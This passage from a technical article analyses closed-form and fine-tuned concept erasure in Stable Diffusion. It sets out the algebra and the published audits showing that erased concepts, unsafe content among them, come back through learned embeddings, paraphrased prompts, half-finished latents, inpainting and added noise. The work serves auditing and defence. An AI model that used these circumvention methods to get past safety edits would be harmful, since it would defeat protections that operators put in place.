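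An edit to "church" could also affect other positions through spillover. The embedding of "church" probably overlaps with the end-of-sequence embedding of a sentence about a church, and the edit shifts the output for the end-of-sequence embedding in proportion to that overlap. But Kim and No found that word embeddings and end-of-sequence embeddings form separate clusters, so the shift should be well short of complete. The edit set may also contain more than its description suggests. Encoding the single word "church" also produces an end-of-sequence embedding and 74 padding embeddings, and an implementation could redirect those along with the word.

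The comparison by Chen and colleagues favours editing more positions. On the same 931 user prompts, unsafe content remained in 8.16 per cent of images after Unified Concept Editing, against 22.8 per cent after their own edit, which changed only the concept words. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the two edits also differed in the words they redirected and in how strongly they protected other concepts. An auditor could settle the question for a given edited model by supplying the concept word's embedding and the later embeddings separately, with clean padding in the remaining positions, and measuring the recovery rate for each.

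## Can other wording or a learned embedding pass through the edited layer?

A closed-form edit specifies the output of $W_k$ and $W_v$ only for its edit set. If some other input gives the output that "puppy" used to give, the denoiser receives the same keys and values as before the edit and draws a puppy. Whether such an input exists is a question about matrices, which a small example can largely answer.

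### An edit in two dimensions

Suppose that an embedding has two numbers instead of 768 and that $W_{\text{old}}$ is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. "Puppy" is $(1,0)$ and "cat" is $(0,1)$. The editor redirects "puppy" to "cat" with an empty preserve set and a penalty weight of $\lambda_2=0.1$. The closed-form solution is

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1.1&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\1&0.1\end{pmatrix},\quad W=BA^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.091&0\\0.909&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

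The input "puppy" now gives $(0.091,\,0.909)$, which is almost a cat, so a test with the plain word would count the edit as a success. But the determinant of $W$ is 0.091, so the matrix is still invertible and every output can be reached from some input. The input $(11,-10)$ gives the old puppy output $(1,0)$, because the top row requires $0.091\,x_1=1$, so $x_1=11$, and the bottom row then requires $x_2=-10$.

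The edit turns ten elevenths of any amount of "puppy" into "cat" and leaves the rest unchanged. An input of 11 units of "puppy" and −10 units of "cat" therefore produces one unit of "puppy", because the 10 units of "cat" created by the edit cancel the −10 in the input. This input is about 15 times as long as the original embedding, and a smaller penalty requires a longer input. With $\lambda_2=0.01$ it would be $(101,-100)$.

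That distance is partly an accident of the example, in which the two concepts have nothing in common. For a single redirected embedding in any number of dimensions, the input that restores the old output is

$$x=c+\frac{\lVert c\rVert^{2}}{\lambda_2+c^{T}c^{*}}\,(c-c^{*}).$$

The embedding $x$ starts at the concept and moves away from the target. The more the concept and the target overlap, the larger the denominator and the shorter the move. If $c$ and $c^{*}$ have length one and an inner product of 0.5, $x$ is only about 2.3 times as long as $c$. Editors usually pick a related target, such as "art" for a painter, so some overlap is probably normal.

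### One filter in front of 32 matrices

A real model has 32 edited matrices, and an input that restores one of them might fail for the others. For Unified Concept Editing it doesn't, because the solution has the form $W=W_{\text{old}}M$ with $M=BA^{-1}$, and $M$ depends only on text embeddings and penalty weights. It is the same matrix in every layer. For any embedding $e$, each edited matrix gives

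$$We=W_{\text{old}}(Me),$$

which is what the original matrix gives for $Me$. The edited model is therefore exactly the original model with a fixed linear filter applied to the text embeddings before they reach the denoiser.

If $M$ is invertible, the edited model can still draw everything the original could. Given the same starting latent, it draws the same image as the original model when the original embeddings are multiplied by $M^{-1}$. The edit therefore changes only which embeddings produce each image. With one redirected embedding, $M$ is invertible unless $c^{T}c^{*} = -\lambda_2$.

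This result applies to a user who can pass embeddings directly to the denoiser. A typed prompt can supply only embeddings that the text encoder can produce, and the algebra does not show that any of these are close to $M^{-1}c$.

An editor could make the matrix singular instead. As the penalty in the example goes to zero, $W$ approaches

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and then no input at all gives an output with anything in the first coordinate. That closes the way to $(1,0)$, but it closes it for everything else that used the first coordinate. If "wolf" is $(0.8,\,0.6)$, it now comes out as $(0,\,1.4)$, on the same axis as the cat, and no other input brings the wolf back.

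If the edit must also preserve "wolf", another input can again produce the old output for "puppy". The matrix with rows $(0,\,1.33)$ and $(1,\,-0.33)$ sends "puppy" exactly to "cat" and leaves "wolf" unchanged, but it sends the input $(0.25,\,0.75)$ to $(1,0)$, the old output for "puppy". This matrix also ruins the output for "cat", because two dimensions leave little room to preserve it, but the conflict between erasing and preserving can occur in any number of dimensions. If the concept's old output is a weighted sum of outputs that the editor preserves exactly, the same weighted sum of the preserved embeddings produces it. An editor who preserves many dog breeds may therefore leave a mixture of their embeddings that still produces "puppy".

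### Finding the input and erasing it

Gong and colleagues turned the search for such an input into part of their erasure method, RECE. They look for a single vector $c'$ that makes all the edited matrices together behave as the original ones did for the concept:

$$\min_{c'}\sum_i\lVert W_i^{\text{new}}c'-W_i^{\text{old}}c\rVert^2 .$$

The sum runs over the key and value matrices of every cross-attention layer. It is quadratic in $c'$, so setting the derivative to zero gives

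$$c'=\Big(\sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\,T}W_i^{\text{new}}\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\,T}W_i^{\text{old}}\Big)c .$$

In the two-dimensional example this is $(11,-10)$. After an ordinary Unified Concept Editing edit, every $W_i^{\text{new}}$ equals $W_i^{\text{old}}M$, so the formula reduces to $M^{-1}c$ and the error is zero in all layers. Gong and colleagues tested the vector on an edited Stable Diffusion 1.4. The model generated landscapes or unrelated pictures when given the erased concept's name, but it generated the concept again when given the derived vector.

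The method then adds $c'$ to the edit set, edits the matrices again, derives a new vector from the result, and repeats. Erasing the unmodified vectors visibly damaged pictures of unrelated things, so Gong and colleagues add a term $\lambda\lVert c'\rVert^2$, which favours shorter vectors even if they restore the old output less exactly. In the two-dimensional example, setting $\lambda = 0.001$ changes the vector from $(11,-10)$ to about $(9.0,-8.2)$, whose output is $(0.82,\,0.01)$, still mostly puppy.

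Their theoretical argument for this term is weak. They prove that erasing a vector of length zero would leave unrelated concepts untouched, but this doesn't establish that a somewhat shorter vector does less harm than a longer one. Their ablation is more convincing. Increasing the weight on the length term raised the CLIP score on ordinary captions and kept both the matrices and the pictures closer to the originals.

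The extra rounds add little time. The whole procedure takes 3.4 seconds on one graphics card, against 1.2 seconds for Unified Concept Editing alone. But they harm the pictures somewhat. The Fréchet Inception Distance from the original model's images on 30,000 ordinary captions was 1.82 after Unified Concept Editing and 2.82 after RECE, run for three rounds to erase a category of unsafe images. For painters' styles, Gong and colleagues used one round. The perceptual distance between original and edited pictures rose from 0.25 to 0.31 for Van Gogh and from 0.05 to 0.08 for other painters. When they ran five rounds on the unsafe category, the vectors derived after the third round no longer showed the concept, and erasing them only harmed normal generation.

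Three rounds don't guarantee that no such input is left. If each round edits the matrices left by the round before, the result is $W_{\text{old}}M_1M_2M_3$, and $M_1M_2M_3$ is invertible because each factor is. The length term also means that the later rounds search only among fairly short vectors. Gong and colleagues' robustness tests fit this reading. On the unsafe category, a tool that searches for prompts with full access to the edited model succeeded in 79.58 per cent of cases after Unified Concept Editing and 65.49 per cent after RECE. The success rate of a tool that works without access to the model's weights fell much further, from 33.10 to 13.38 per cent.

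### Learning an embedding from pictures

An auditor who lacks the original matrices can look for the input by trial and error. The usual technique is Textual Inversion, which researchers designed for personalization, to teach a model a new word for somebody's own cat or teapot. The auditor collects a few pictures of the concept, adds noise to them, and has the frozen model predict the noise while a made-up word stands in the prompt. Only the vector $v$ for that word changes, until the predictions are as good as they can be:

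$$v_*=\arg\min_{v}\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,v,t)\rVert^2 .$$

The vector $v$ replaces an ordinary token's vector at the input to the text encoder. The encoder's 12 layers then mix $v$ into the positions after it, just as they mix "puppy" into the co-existing words that follow it.

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) were the first to test erasure with learned embeddings, in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested all seven erasure methods for Stable Diffusion that they knew of in September 2023. They did not allow changes to the weights, since anyone with enough pictures can retrain a concept into a model. On ten object classes with 500 images each, a classifier found the erased object in an average of 9.89 per cent of images across the seven methods when the prompt used the object's name,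 and in 57.94 per cent when a learned embedding replaced the name.

For Unified Concept Editing, the average rose from 2.9 to 59.4 per cent, but results varied widely between classes. Churches rose from 10.0 to 82.2 per cent, and French horns rose from 0.4 to 99.4 per cent, which is as often as the original model drew them. Golf balls reached only 18.6 per cent, although the original model drew them 96.2 per cent of the time. The cassette player reached 2.8 per cent, but that means little because the original model drew it only 6.4 per cent of the time.

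Pham and colleagues proposed that erasure methods act as input filters, which block the inputs their developers tested but leave the concept in the model under a different embedding. This was a hypothesis about the seven methods as a group, based on how the models behaved, but it is literally true of Unified Concept Editing, where $M$ is the filter.

Later tests of the same kind on Stable Diffusion 1.4 gave larger numbers. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) erased ten objects and three painters' styles, and also tested RECE. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) used ten everyday classes, such as airplane, frog and truck, and found them with an object detector.

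| Test | Edit | Recovery rate, plain prompts | Recovery rate, learned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues, 10 objects | Unified Concept Editing | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 10 objects and 3 styles | Unified Concept Editing | 4.4% | 71.2% |
| Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 10 objects and 3 styles | RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% |
| Weng and colleagues, 10 classes | Unified Concept Editing | 18.5% | 90.4% |

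Rows from different studies are not strictly comparable because the studies used different concepts and detectors. The two rows from Lu, Kriplani and colleagues can be compared with each other, and they show that finding and erasing extra vectors gave a little protection.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues also ran a search that optimizes the tokens of a prompt, and RECE did much better against it. The search brought the concept back in 26.8 per cent of images after Unified Concept Editing and 7.2 per cent after RECE. A plausible reason is that token searches can only use the vocabulary's existing vectors, while Textual Inversion can learn any vector. If so, RECE blocked most of the vectors near the concept that words can produce, but not those in between.

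Two fine-tuned models from the same study suggest that changing only the cross-attention layers leaves a model more vulnerable to learned embeddings. Both use Erased Stable Diffusion, which trains the denoiser to steer away from a concept. With learned embeddings, the rate for the variant that trains only the cross-attention layers rose from 3.6 to 65.9 per cent, about as bad as the closed-form edits. The rate for the variant that trains more of the denoiser rose from 1.0 to 31.8 per cent. Three other methods stayed below 7 per cent but did a lot of damage to unrelated concepts. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues also ran the edited models with images as input, which tests the unedited layers more than $W_k$ and $W_v$.

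A concept seems to occupy a handful of directions, more than an edit set with one or two vectors covers but far fewer than the embedding's 768 dimensions. *SuMa* (2025) repeats the search on Stable Diffusion 1.4, learning a new embedding for the concept in each round after removing the earlier ones. In the first four rounds, the new embeddings still carried a lot of information about every concept. By the fifth, celebrities, golf balls and Van Gogh's style had probably been removed, and for other concepts the new embeddings mostly repeated features of the old ones. Removing the whole subspace spanned by the first three embeddings was enough to make all the later ones ineffective.

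### Does the embedding bring the concept with it?

One objection to these tests is that the auditor trains the embedding on pictures of the concept, so the embedding may supply the information about a church's appearance and the model may only render it. In that case, the tests would show nothing about what the edited model kept.

Some of Pham and colleagues' own results support the objection. They asked 50 people to rate, on a five-point scale, how closely a picture matched a painter's real work. The erased models averaged 1.31 without learned embeddings and 3.7 with them. The second score was higher than the original model's score with the painter's name, so the embeddings must have captured some information from the example pictures.

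Pham and colleagues checked how far this goes in two ways. First, they learned embeddings for four animated film characters on the unedited model. This worked well for Sonic and Miles Morales, who appear often in the kind of web data used for training, and much worse for Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099, who are rare or absent there. Second, they trained two small models on handwritten digits, one of them without the digit 0, and Textual Inversion drew a worse 0 with that model. Both results suggest that Textual Inversion relies on what the model has already learned. However, the evidence is example pictures rather than measured rates, and the technique did not fail completely on rare or missing concepts. Measuring the recovery rate on a full-scale model trained without churches would show how much of the 82.2 per cent for churches comes from the pictures used to learn the embedding.

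The learned vector could also encode attributes that usually appear with the concept rather than the concept itself. *PROBE* (2026), a learned-embedding test for text-to-video models, warns that this may happen when the vector is trained on reconstruction alone. An embedding for "church" might mostly encode a spire against an evening sky, and a lenient classifier would still count the picture as a church. *PROBE* adds a second training term that ties the vector to the original concept's structure in space and time.

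Moving embeddings between models gives better evidence. Weng and colleagues learned embeddings on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used them in the edited models. If a vector carried the whole appearance of an airplane, it should work about as well in an edited model as one learned there, but the transferred embeddings did much worse. For Unified Concept Editing, the recovery rate was 90.4 per cent with embeddings learned on the edited model and 35.7 per cent with transferred ones, against 18.5 per cent for plain text. For Erased Stable Diffusion, it fell from 91.1 to 41.2 per cent. For Receler, a method that trains against adversarial prompts, it fell from 56.0 to 12.4 per cent, slightly below the rate for plain text. Most of a vector's success therefore depends on its fit to one particular set of matrices, as one would expect if it directs the model to an appearance the model can still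 generate rather than supplying that appearance itself.

Embeddings do transfer in the other direction, from an edited model to the original. Pham and colleagues took embeddings learned on models with Van Gogh's style erased, put them into the original model, and got Van Gogh's style. The two-dimensional example predicts this asymmetry. An embedding learned on the original model is near $(1,0)$, which the edited matrix turns into a cat. An embedding learned on the edited model is near $(11,-10)$, which the original matrix maps to an exaggerated puppy.

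Weng and colleagues then added slight random noise to the example pictures before learning the embeddings on the original model. The recovery rate of the transferred embeddings rose from 35.7 to 54.2 per cent for Unified Concept Editing and from 41.2 to 74.0 per cent for Erased Stable Diffusion. They attribute this to a drift in the embeddings' meaning. A vector that drifts away from the concept's usual embedding overlaps less with the embedding in the edit set, so the edit shifts it less.

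For closed-form edits, RECE's derivation is better evidence against the objection than any of these tests. It computes $c'$ from the old matrices, the new matrices and the embedding of the concept's name. Because it uses no images of the concept, $c'$ can't bring in an appearance from outside, yet the model still generated the erased concept from it.

### Ordinary words

Few users optimize vectors, so for a public service it matters more whether ordinary language gets past the edit. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) is a benchmark that tests this with 206 concepts, 79 of them everyday objects. For each object, ChatGPT wrote synonyms, short descriptions and long descriptions that never use the name, and people checked that the descriptions fitted. One long description of "dog" mentions a loyal companion with a wagging tail. The models generated 30 images per prompt, and a classifier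 checked whether each image contained the object. The table gives the recovery rates for objects in models based on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| How the prompt refers to the object | Original model | Unified Concept Editing | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 94.3% | 17.4% | 1.4% |
| Synonym or alias | 59.1% | 19.9% | 9.5% |
| Short description | 70.7% | 22.0% | 23.6% |
| Long description | 76.8% | 26.2% | 29.5% |

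The original model's column is needed for comparison because even that model draws the object less often from a description than from its name. With Unified Concept Editing, the edited model drew the object about 18 per cent as often as the original when the prompt named it, and about 34 per cent as often when a long description replaced the name. For MACE, those figures are 1.5 and 38 per cent. MACE's training stage targets the concept's name, so it doesn't act on a prompt that omits the name, and MACE's large lead in the first row is gone by the third.

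Descriptions probably work because the unedited text encoder still links wagging tails to dogs, whether or not the word "dog" appears. Erasure by fine-tuning has the same gap. In EMMA, Erased Stable Diffusion went from 10.3 per cent when prompts named the concept to 38.3 per cent when they described it at length. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the model's noise predictions before and after this method erased one word. The prediction for a close synonym changed a lot, while the predictions for three more loosely related terms hardly changed.

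Paraphrase leakage has been found mainly for objects, and descriptions are a much weaker test of erasure for people and styles. The original model drew the right celebrity from a long description only 7.5 per cent of the time and the right art style 10.9 per cent of the time, so a near-zero score from an edited model is weak evidence of erasure. Wei and colleagues make the same point about celebrities.

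### Edits built from what the layer passes on

If many different phrasings lead to a puppy, an editor could try to collect more of them or stop describing the concept by its wording. The abstract of *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models*, a 2026 conference paper, argues for the second option and presents a method named PURE. The later version by Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026), *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, renames the method CASE. The method uses cross-attention activations, which are the weighted averages of values that each image cell receives. Each average runs over all 77 token positions, so it includes whatever the end-of-sequence and padding tokens contribute.

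Moon and colleagues first tested whether activations describe a concept better than text embeddings do. They took six short prompts per concept, such as "art by" and a painter's name, and found the main directions of variation in the prompts' text embeddings and in the activations they cause during denoising. They trained a simple classifier on each set of directions to recognize the concept, then tested both on new, more varied prompts. The activation classifier recognized about five times as many of these prompts as the text-embedding classifier, averaged over styles, fictional characters and celebrities.

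To build the edit, the method runs the original model briefly on the six prompts and on similar prompts for concepts to keep. In each layer it computes a projection $P_F$ onto the main directions of the concept to forget and a projection $P_R$ onto those of the concepts to keep. It then changes the matrices to

$$W^{\text{new}}=E\,W_{\text{old}},\qquad E=I-P_F(I-P_R).$$

$E$ leaves everything in the subspace to keep as it was. Outside that subspace, it removes the part that lies along the forgotten directions.

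The new factor multiplies $W_{\text{old}}$ on the left, not on the right as in Unified Concept Editing, and it differs from layer to layer. The edit is therefore no longer equivalent to applying one filter to the embedding and then running the original model, so an embedding that restores the old output in one layer will generally fail to do so in the others. Protecting some concepts still conflicts with erasing others, because $E$ sends a vector to zero only if it lies in the forgotten subspace and is orthogonal to the whole subspace to keep. A forgotten direction that overlaps even slightly with the subspace to keep is only partly blocked.

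An experiment by Moon and colleagues on the cartoon character Pikachu shows the same conflict in pictures. With no concepts to keep, edits from text and edits from activations both suppressed Pikachu well but badly damaged other characters. As the researchers increased the number of characters to keep, up to 30, Pikachu came back quickly with the text edits and more slowly with the activation edits.

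They also compared their method with others on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 10,000 differently worded prompts for each concept. They used a detector to check for the erased concept and, in separate images, for nine related concepts that the model should still be able to generate.

| Concepts | Measure | Original model | Unified Concept Editing | CASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painters' styles | Erased concept found | 65.5% | 37.2% | 20.7% |
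| Painters' styles | Related concepts found | 63.6% | 14.0% | 60.1% |
| Fictional characters | Erased concept found | 85.5% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| Fictional characters | Related concepts found | 66.3% | 48.2% | 59.8% |
| Celebrities | Erased concept found | 68.5% | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| Celebrities | Related concepts found | 62.1% | 47.4% | 60.7% |

For styles, CASE is much better at both suppressing the target and sparing other concepts. For characters and celebrities, Unified Concept Editing suppresses more but spares less. Its results are hard to reconcile with the conference abstract, which says that paraphrases "consistently bypass the edit" when the editor builds it from text, because the edit let a character through in only 1.1 per cent of 10,000 images. The difference may lie in the prompts, since the appendix describes the benchmark's prompts as direct, while the abstract is about prompts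 that never name the concept. EMMA's descriptions would be a better test of the abstract's claim, but Wei and colleagues did not include PURE in their comparison.

Moon and colleagues ran the learned-embedding test only for a category of unsafe images. They kept no other concepts in that test, so $E$ is $I-P_F$, a singular matrix that removes the forgotten directions from the output of every key and value matrix in all 16 layers. Learned embeddings still brought the content back in 23.2 per cent of cases, against 51.4 per cent for Unified Concept Editing. The model's score on neighbouring concepts fell from 0.609 to 0.402, whereas Unified Concept Editing kept it at 0.571. Some attempts still succeeded either because the activations from the 50 prompts used to make the edit missed some of the directions that matter, or because the denoiser can generate the same images from keys and values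 with no component in those directions.

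## Does the rest of the denoiser still respond to the concept?

Most of the denoiser's layers process the image, and a closed-form edit leaves them unchanged. If something other than the prompt introduces early features of a puppy into the latent or the activations, these layers may still complete it, depending on how much of the puppy they can generate without text.

### How a half-finished puppy gets finished

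Self-attention uses the same formula as cross-attention, and *AID* (2024) treats it as a special case. The difference is that the image supplies the keys and values as well as the queries:

$$\varphi_i'=\varphi_i+\sum_j\alpha_{ij}\,W_v^{\text{self}}\varphi_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\underset{j}{\text{softmax}}\left(\frac{(W_q^{\text{self}}\varphi_i)\cdot(W_k^{\text{self}}\varphi_j)}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

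Here $\varphi_i$ denotes the features of cell $i$, the sum runs over every cell of the grid, and the formula contains no text embedding. Suppose the puppy's left ear has taken shape and the right one is still blurred. The queries from the blurred cells match the keys at the left ear fairly well, so those cells receive values from the left ear, and the right ear gets similar fur and colour.

A convolution applies the same filter at every position of the grid, and a filter that responds to a piece of outline or a patch of fur can continue it into the next cell. The U-Net also runs convolutions on coarser versions of the grid, where one filter window covers a large part of the picture, so convolutions can extend large shapes such as a body as well as small details such as a whisker.

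The denoiser learned to do this because its training included pictures at every noise level. When a picture is only slightly noisy, the visible shapes are a much better guide to what is missing than the caption is. A simplified calculation shows how strong that guidance can be. Write the noisy latent as $z_t=a_tx+b_t\epsilon$, where $x$ is the clean latent, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $b_t$ shrinks as denoising proceeds. If only two clean pictures were possible, a puppy and a cat, the odds between them given the latent and the prompt $c$ would be

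$$\frac{p(x_{\text{puppy}}\mid z_t,c)}{p(x_{\text{cat}}\mid z_t,c)}=\frac{p(x_{\text{puppy}}\mid c)}{p(x_{\text{cat}}\mid c)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{\lVert z_t-a_tx_{\text{cat}}\rVert^2-\lVert z_t-a_tx_{\text{puppy}}\rVert^2}{2b_t^2}\right).$$

The first factor depends on the prompt and the second on the noisy picture. An edit to $W_k$ and $W_v$ mainly changes the first. If the edit lowers the odds of a puppy to 1 to 99, the puppy is still the more likely picture once the exponent passes 4.6, the natural logarithm of 99. That exponent adds up small differences over 16,384 numbers and grows as the noise shrinks. A real denoiser only approximates this rule, and there are far more than two possible pictures, but the noisy picture should still matter more than the prompt after a certain point.

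*Faster Diffusion via Temporal Attention Decomposition* (2024) reports that in Stable Diffusion 2.1, bypassing cross-attention after the first 10 steps made no difference to the final image, but bypassing it during the initial steps changed the image noticeably. The text seems to determine what the picture shows early on, and the later steps mostly add detail. If the same holds for version 1.4, a cross-attention edit has most of its effect in the first few steps.

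*Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (Tian, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It argues that the text embedding largely determines the meaning of the image, so erasing a concept there is enough to keep it out of the image. This is reasonable when the picture starts from random noise, because only the prompt then specifies a puppy. The argument doesn't cover a latent that already contains part of one.

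Newer methods still leave the image layers unchanged. The method in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong et al., 2026) trains only $W_k$ and $W_v$ in Stable Diffusion 1.4. To protect neighbouring concepts, such as other celebrities when the target is one celebrity, one term in its training objective ties the noise prediction for the empty prompt to the original model's at the first denoising step. Chatthee and colleagues test robustness with two searches for inputs that restore the concept, and both work through the prompt.

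### Letting the original model start the picture

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, whose learned-embedding results appear in the previous section, also tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with visual context to distinguish two things an erasure method might do. It might steer the model away from the concept but leave it able to generate the concept, which they call guidance-based avoidance, or it might make the concept unlikely regardless of steering, which they call destruction-based removal.

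In their completion test, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps with a prompt that names the concept. The edited model then runs the remaining steps on the unfinished latent with the same prompt. After 5 steps the latent is still mostly noise, but it already partly determines the final picture.

They compared seven methods. Two are closed-form edits, Unified Concept Editing (UCE) and RECE. Two are variants of Erased Stable Diffusion: ESD-x, which trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u, which trains the rest of the U-Net. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) inspected copies of ESD-u for *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* and found that all the changes lay outside the cross-attention projections. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training objective, so the model gets worse at denoising pictures of the concept. The task-vector method trains the model to draw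 the concept more, then moves the weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for prompts that bring the concept back and fine-tunes against them.

| Method | Concept found, plain prompt | Concept found, original model ran 5 steps | Concept found, original model ran 10 steps | Unrelated concepts drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
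| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

The classifier found the concept in 78.0 per cent of pictures made entirely by the original model. After a 10-step start, the UCE model got about four fifths of the way back to that rate. Van Gogh's style came back in a UCE model after a 5-step start.

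UCE may do so badly here partly because Lu, Kriplani and colleagues redirected each concept to the empty prompt, which does almost nothing to steer the image away from a church that has already begun to form. Redirecting "church" to "bicycle" would steer the image toward something else, and the recovery rate might be lower.

Comparing ESD-x with ESD-u gives the most direct evidence on whether the unedited layers matter, because the two apply the same training idea to different parts of the network. When the original model runs the first 5 steps, the results are close, at 37.8 per cent for ESD-x and 32.5 per cent for ESD-u, with a reported spread of about 3 points on each figure. When it runs the first 10, the gap widens to 18 points. The five extra steps add 17 points for ESD-x and 19 for UCE but only 4 for ESD-u. A clearer half-finished picture helps a model much more when its image layers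 are intact than when they have been changed.

RECE gained just 9 points from the extra steps, even though it changes only $W_k$ and $W_v$, like UCE. Its additional rounds of erasure probably make the text steer the image away from the concept more strongly, so the image layers are not the whole explanation.

The completion test alone can't show how much of the concept is already in the starting latent. *Do Concept Replacement Techniques Really Erase Unacceptable Concepts?* (2025) notes that a denoiser starting from a noised picture has information about the original picture. In this test, the original model, which could generate a church, ran the first 5 or 10 steps. If those steps determined the outcome, any competent denoiser would finish the church, even one that had never been trained on images of churches.

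The gradient-ascent model partly tests whether the starting latent is enough by itself to produce the concept. Given the same kind of latent, it produced the concept in only 1.1 per cent of cases after 5 steps and 3.2 per cent after 10, so the latent is not enough. General damage to the model is part of the reason, since it drew unrelated concepts correctly only 52.2 per cent of the time, but that is still far more often than it produced the erased ones.

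Still, gradient ascent is an imperfect comparison, because it trains a model to do badly on churches, which is different from never having learned about them. A model trained this way may turn a half-formed church into something else, whereas a model that had never learned about churches would have followed the outline. The proper control would be a full-scale model trained without churches, which is missing here, as it was in the learned-embedding tests. Its recovery rate might fall anywhere between 1.1 and 42.7 per cent, and only recovery above that rate would count as knowledge that UCE left in the weights. The same problem is more severe for inversion, a related approach that computes the starting latent from a finished picture.

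### Filling a hole in a picture

In the inpainting test, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues took pictures of the concept from the original model, covered the middle of each with a white square, and had the edited model fill it in, using an inpainting pipeline based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. A model with no knowledge of French horns should not be able to paint the missing part of one.

Every method fails by the classifier's measure. The classifier found the concept in 77.7 per cent of pictures filled in by the original model, 69.1 per cent for both UCE and ESD-x, 68.5 for ESD-u and 61.7 for gradient ascent. It seems unlikely that gradient ascent, which fell to 1.1 per cent in the completion test, kept nearly as much of the concept as UCE. The simpler explanation is that the classifier scores the whole picture. The filled-in square is 225 by 225 pixels in a 512 by 512 picture, or 19 per cent of the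 area, and the rest still shows the original model's church. A classifier can recognize a church from its roof and walls whatever is in the square. To measure what the edited model contributes, an auditor would need the classifier's score on the same pictures with something irrelevant in the square. The percentages show only that the differences between methods are small compared with what the surroundings contribute.

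Lu, Kriplani and colleagues also computed a more informative CLIP score, on the square alone. It was 29.5 for the original model, 26.9 for UCE, 26.8 for ESD-x, 26.3 for RECE, 25.9 for the task vector, 24.8 for gradient ascent, 23.9 for ESD-u and 22.7 for STEREO. The two ESD variants differ by almost 3 points, in the direction expected from the role of the image layers. The standard deviations across concepts are about 3, so it would be unwise to rank methods that are a point apart.

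Filling in a missing square also tests different things for styles and for objects. The visible part of a Van Gogh painting is full of his brushstrokes, and self-attention can copy them into the square even if the weights retain nothing about Van Gogh. The task-vector model, which resisted learned embeddings, still filled in a recognizable *Starry Night*. The style may have survived in the weights, or the model may only be continuing a texture. A French horn is harder to complete by copying, since the valves in the middle don't look like the bell at the edge. A separate score for objects, taken inside the square, would be better evidence of retained knowledge than the average over objects and styles.

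### Adding noise on the way

Unlike the completion and inpainting tests, another test by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues doesn't supply part of a picture. It keeps the prompt the same and involves no optimization, but adds extra random noise to the latent after each denoising step, which lets the process explore more widely than usual. If the edit only steers the model off its usual path to a church, the added noise might put it back on that path or a nearby one.

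This test used 24 combinations of settings for each prompt and kept the picture that CLIP rated closest to the concept. The classifier found the concept in 30.7 per cent of the selected pictures for ESD-x, 27.7 for ESD-u, 21.9 for UCE, 13.0 for RECE, 11.0 for the task vector, 2.7 for gradient ascent and 1.1 for STEREO. In some cases the test brought back a church where both learned embeddings and a search over prompt tokens had failed.

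The selection step makes these figures hard to interpret. If a single try has probability $p$ of showing the concept, and the tries are independent, at least one of 24 succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^{24}.$$

For $p=0.01$ this is 21 per cent. A model that generates the concept once in a hundred tries could therefore score about as high as UCE did, if CLIP selects the successful image. The formula is only a rough guide, because real tries with the same prompt are not independent.

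Some ordinary samplers, the rules that turn the predicted noise into the next latent, also add randomness at each step. With two such samplers at their usual noise levels, UCE models generated the erased concept in 18.3 and 16.9 per cent of cases, so the stronger noise raised the rate by only a few points. For ESD-u, the stronger noise raised the rate from about 13 to 27.7 per cent. Most studies measure erasure with plain prompts and a deterministic sampler, which misses these failures.

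Shi and colleagues later ran the noise test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a single try per picture, as a baseline for their own audit. They chose prompts and seeds on which the edited model did not draw the concept, so the rate without added noise was zero. One noisy try restored the concept in 4 per cent of cases on average and in 9 per cent for everyday objects. Random noise can therefore sometimes restore the concept in one try, but the 2025 figures probably come mostly from trying many times.

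The test is valuable because it gives the model so little help. Random noise contains no information about churches, and CLIP only chooses among pictures that the edited model has already made. A clear success is therefore good evidence that the model can still draw the concept, while a low success rate shows only that random noise seldom leads the model to it. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that added noise makes the concept's return possible. But they assume that the edited model still responds weakly to the concept in some region of latent space, which is what the test is meant to find out. They also show only that the probability is above zero, not that it is large enough to matter.

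On their project page, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues describe a variant that replaces the random push with a directed one. They train a small classifier to detect the concept in noisy latents. At each step, they move the latent slightly in the direction that makes the classifier more confident that the concept is present. This brought back traces of the concept even in models that had withstood the other tests. The method is more sensitive, but because the classifier learned from examples of the concept, the auditor can no longer be sure that everything in the picture came from the edited model.

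### Changing the activations inside the edited model

An auditor can also intervene in the denoiser instead of the latent. Shi and colleagues do this with SAE-Audit, which compares the activations of the original and edited models, identifies what the edit weakened, and restores some of it. The edited model's weights and the prompt stay the same.

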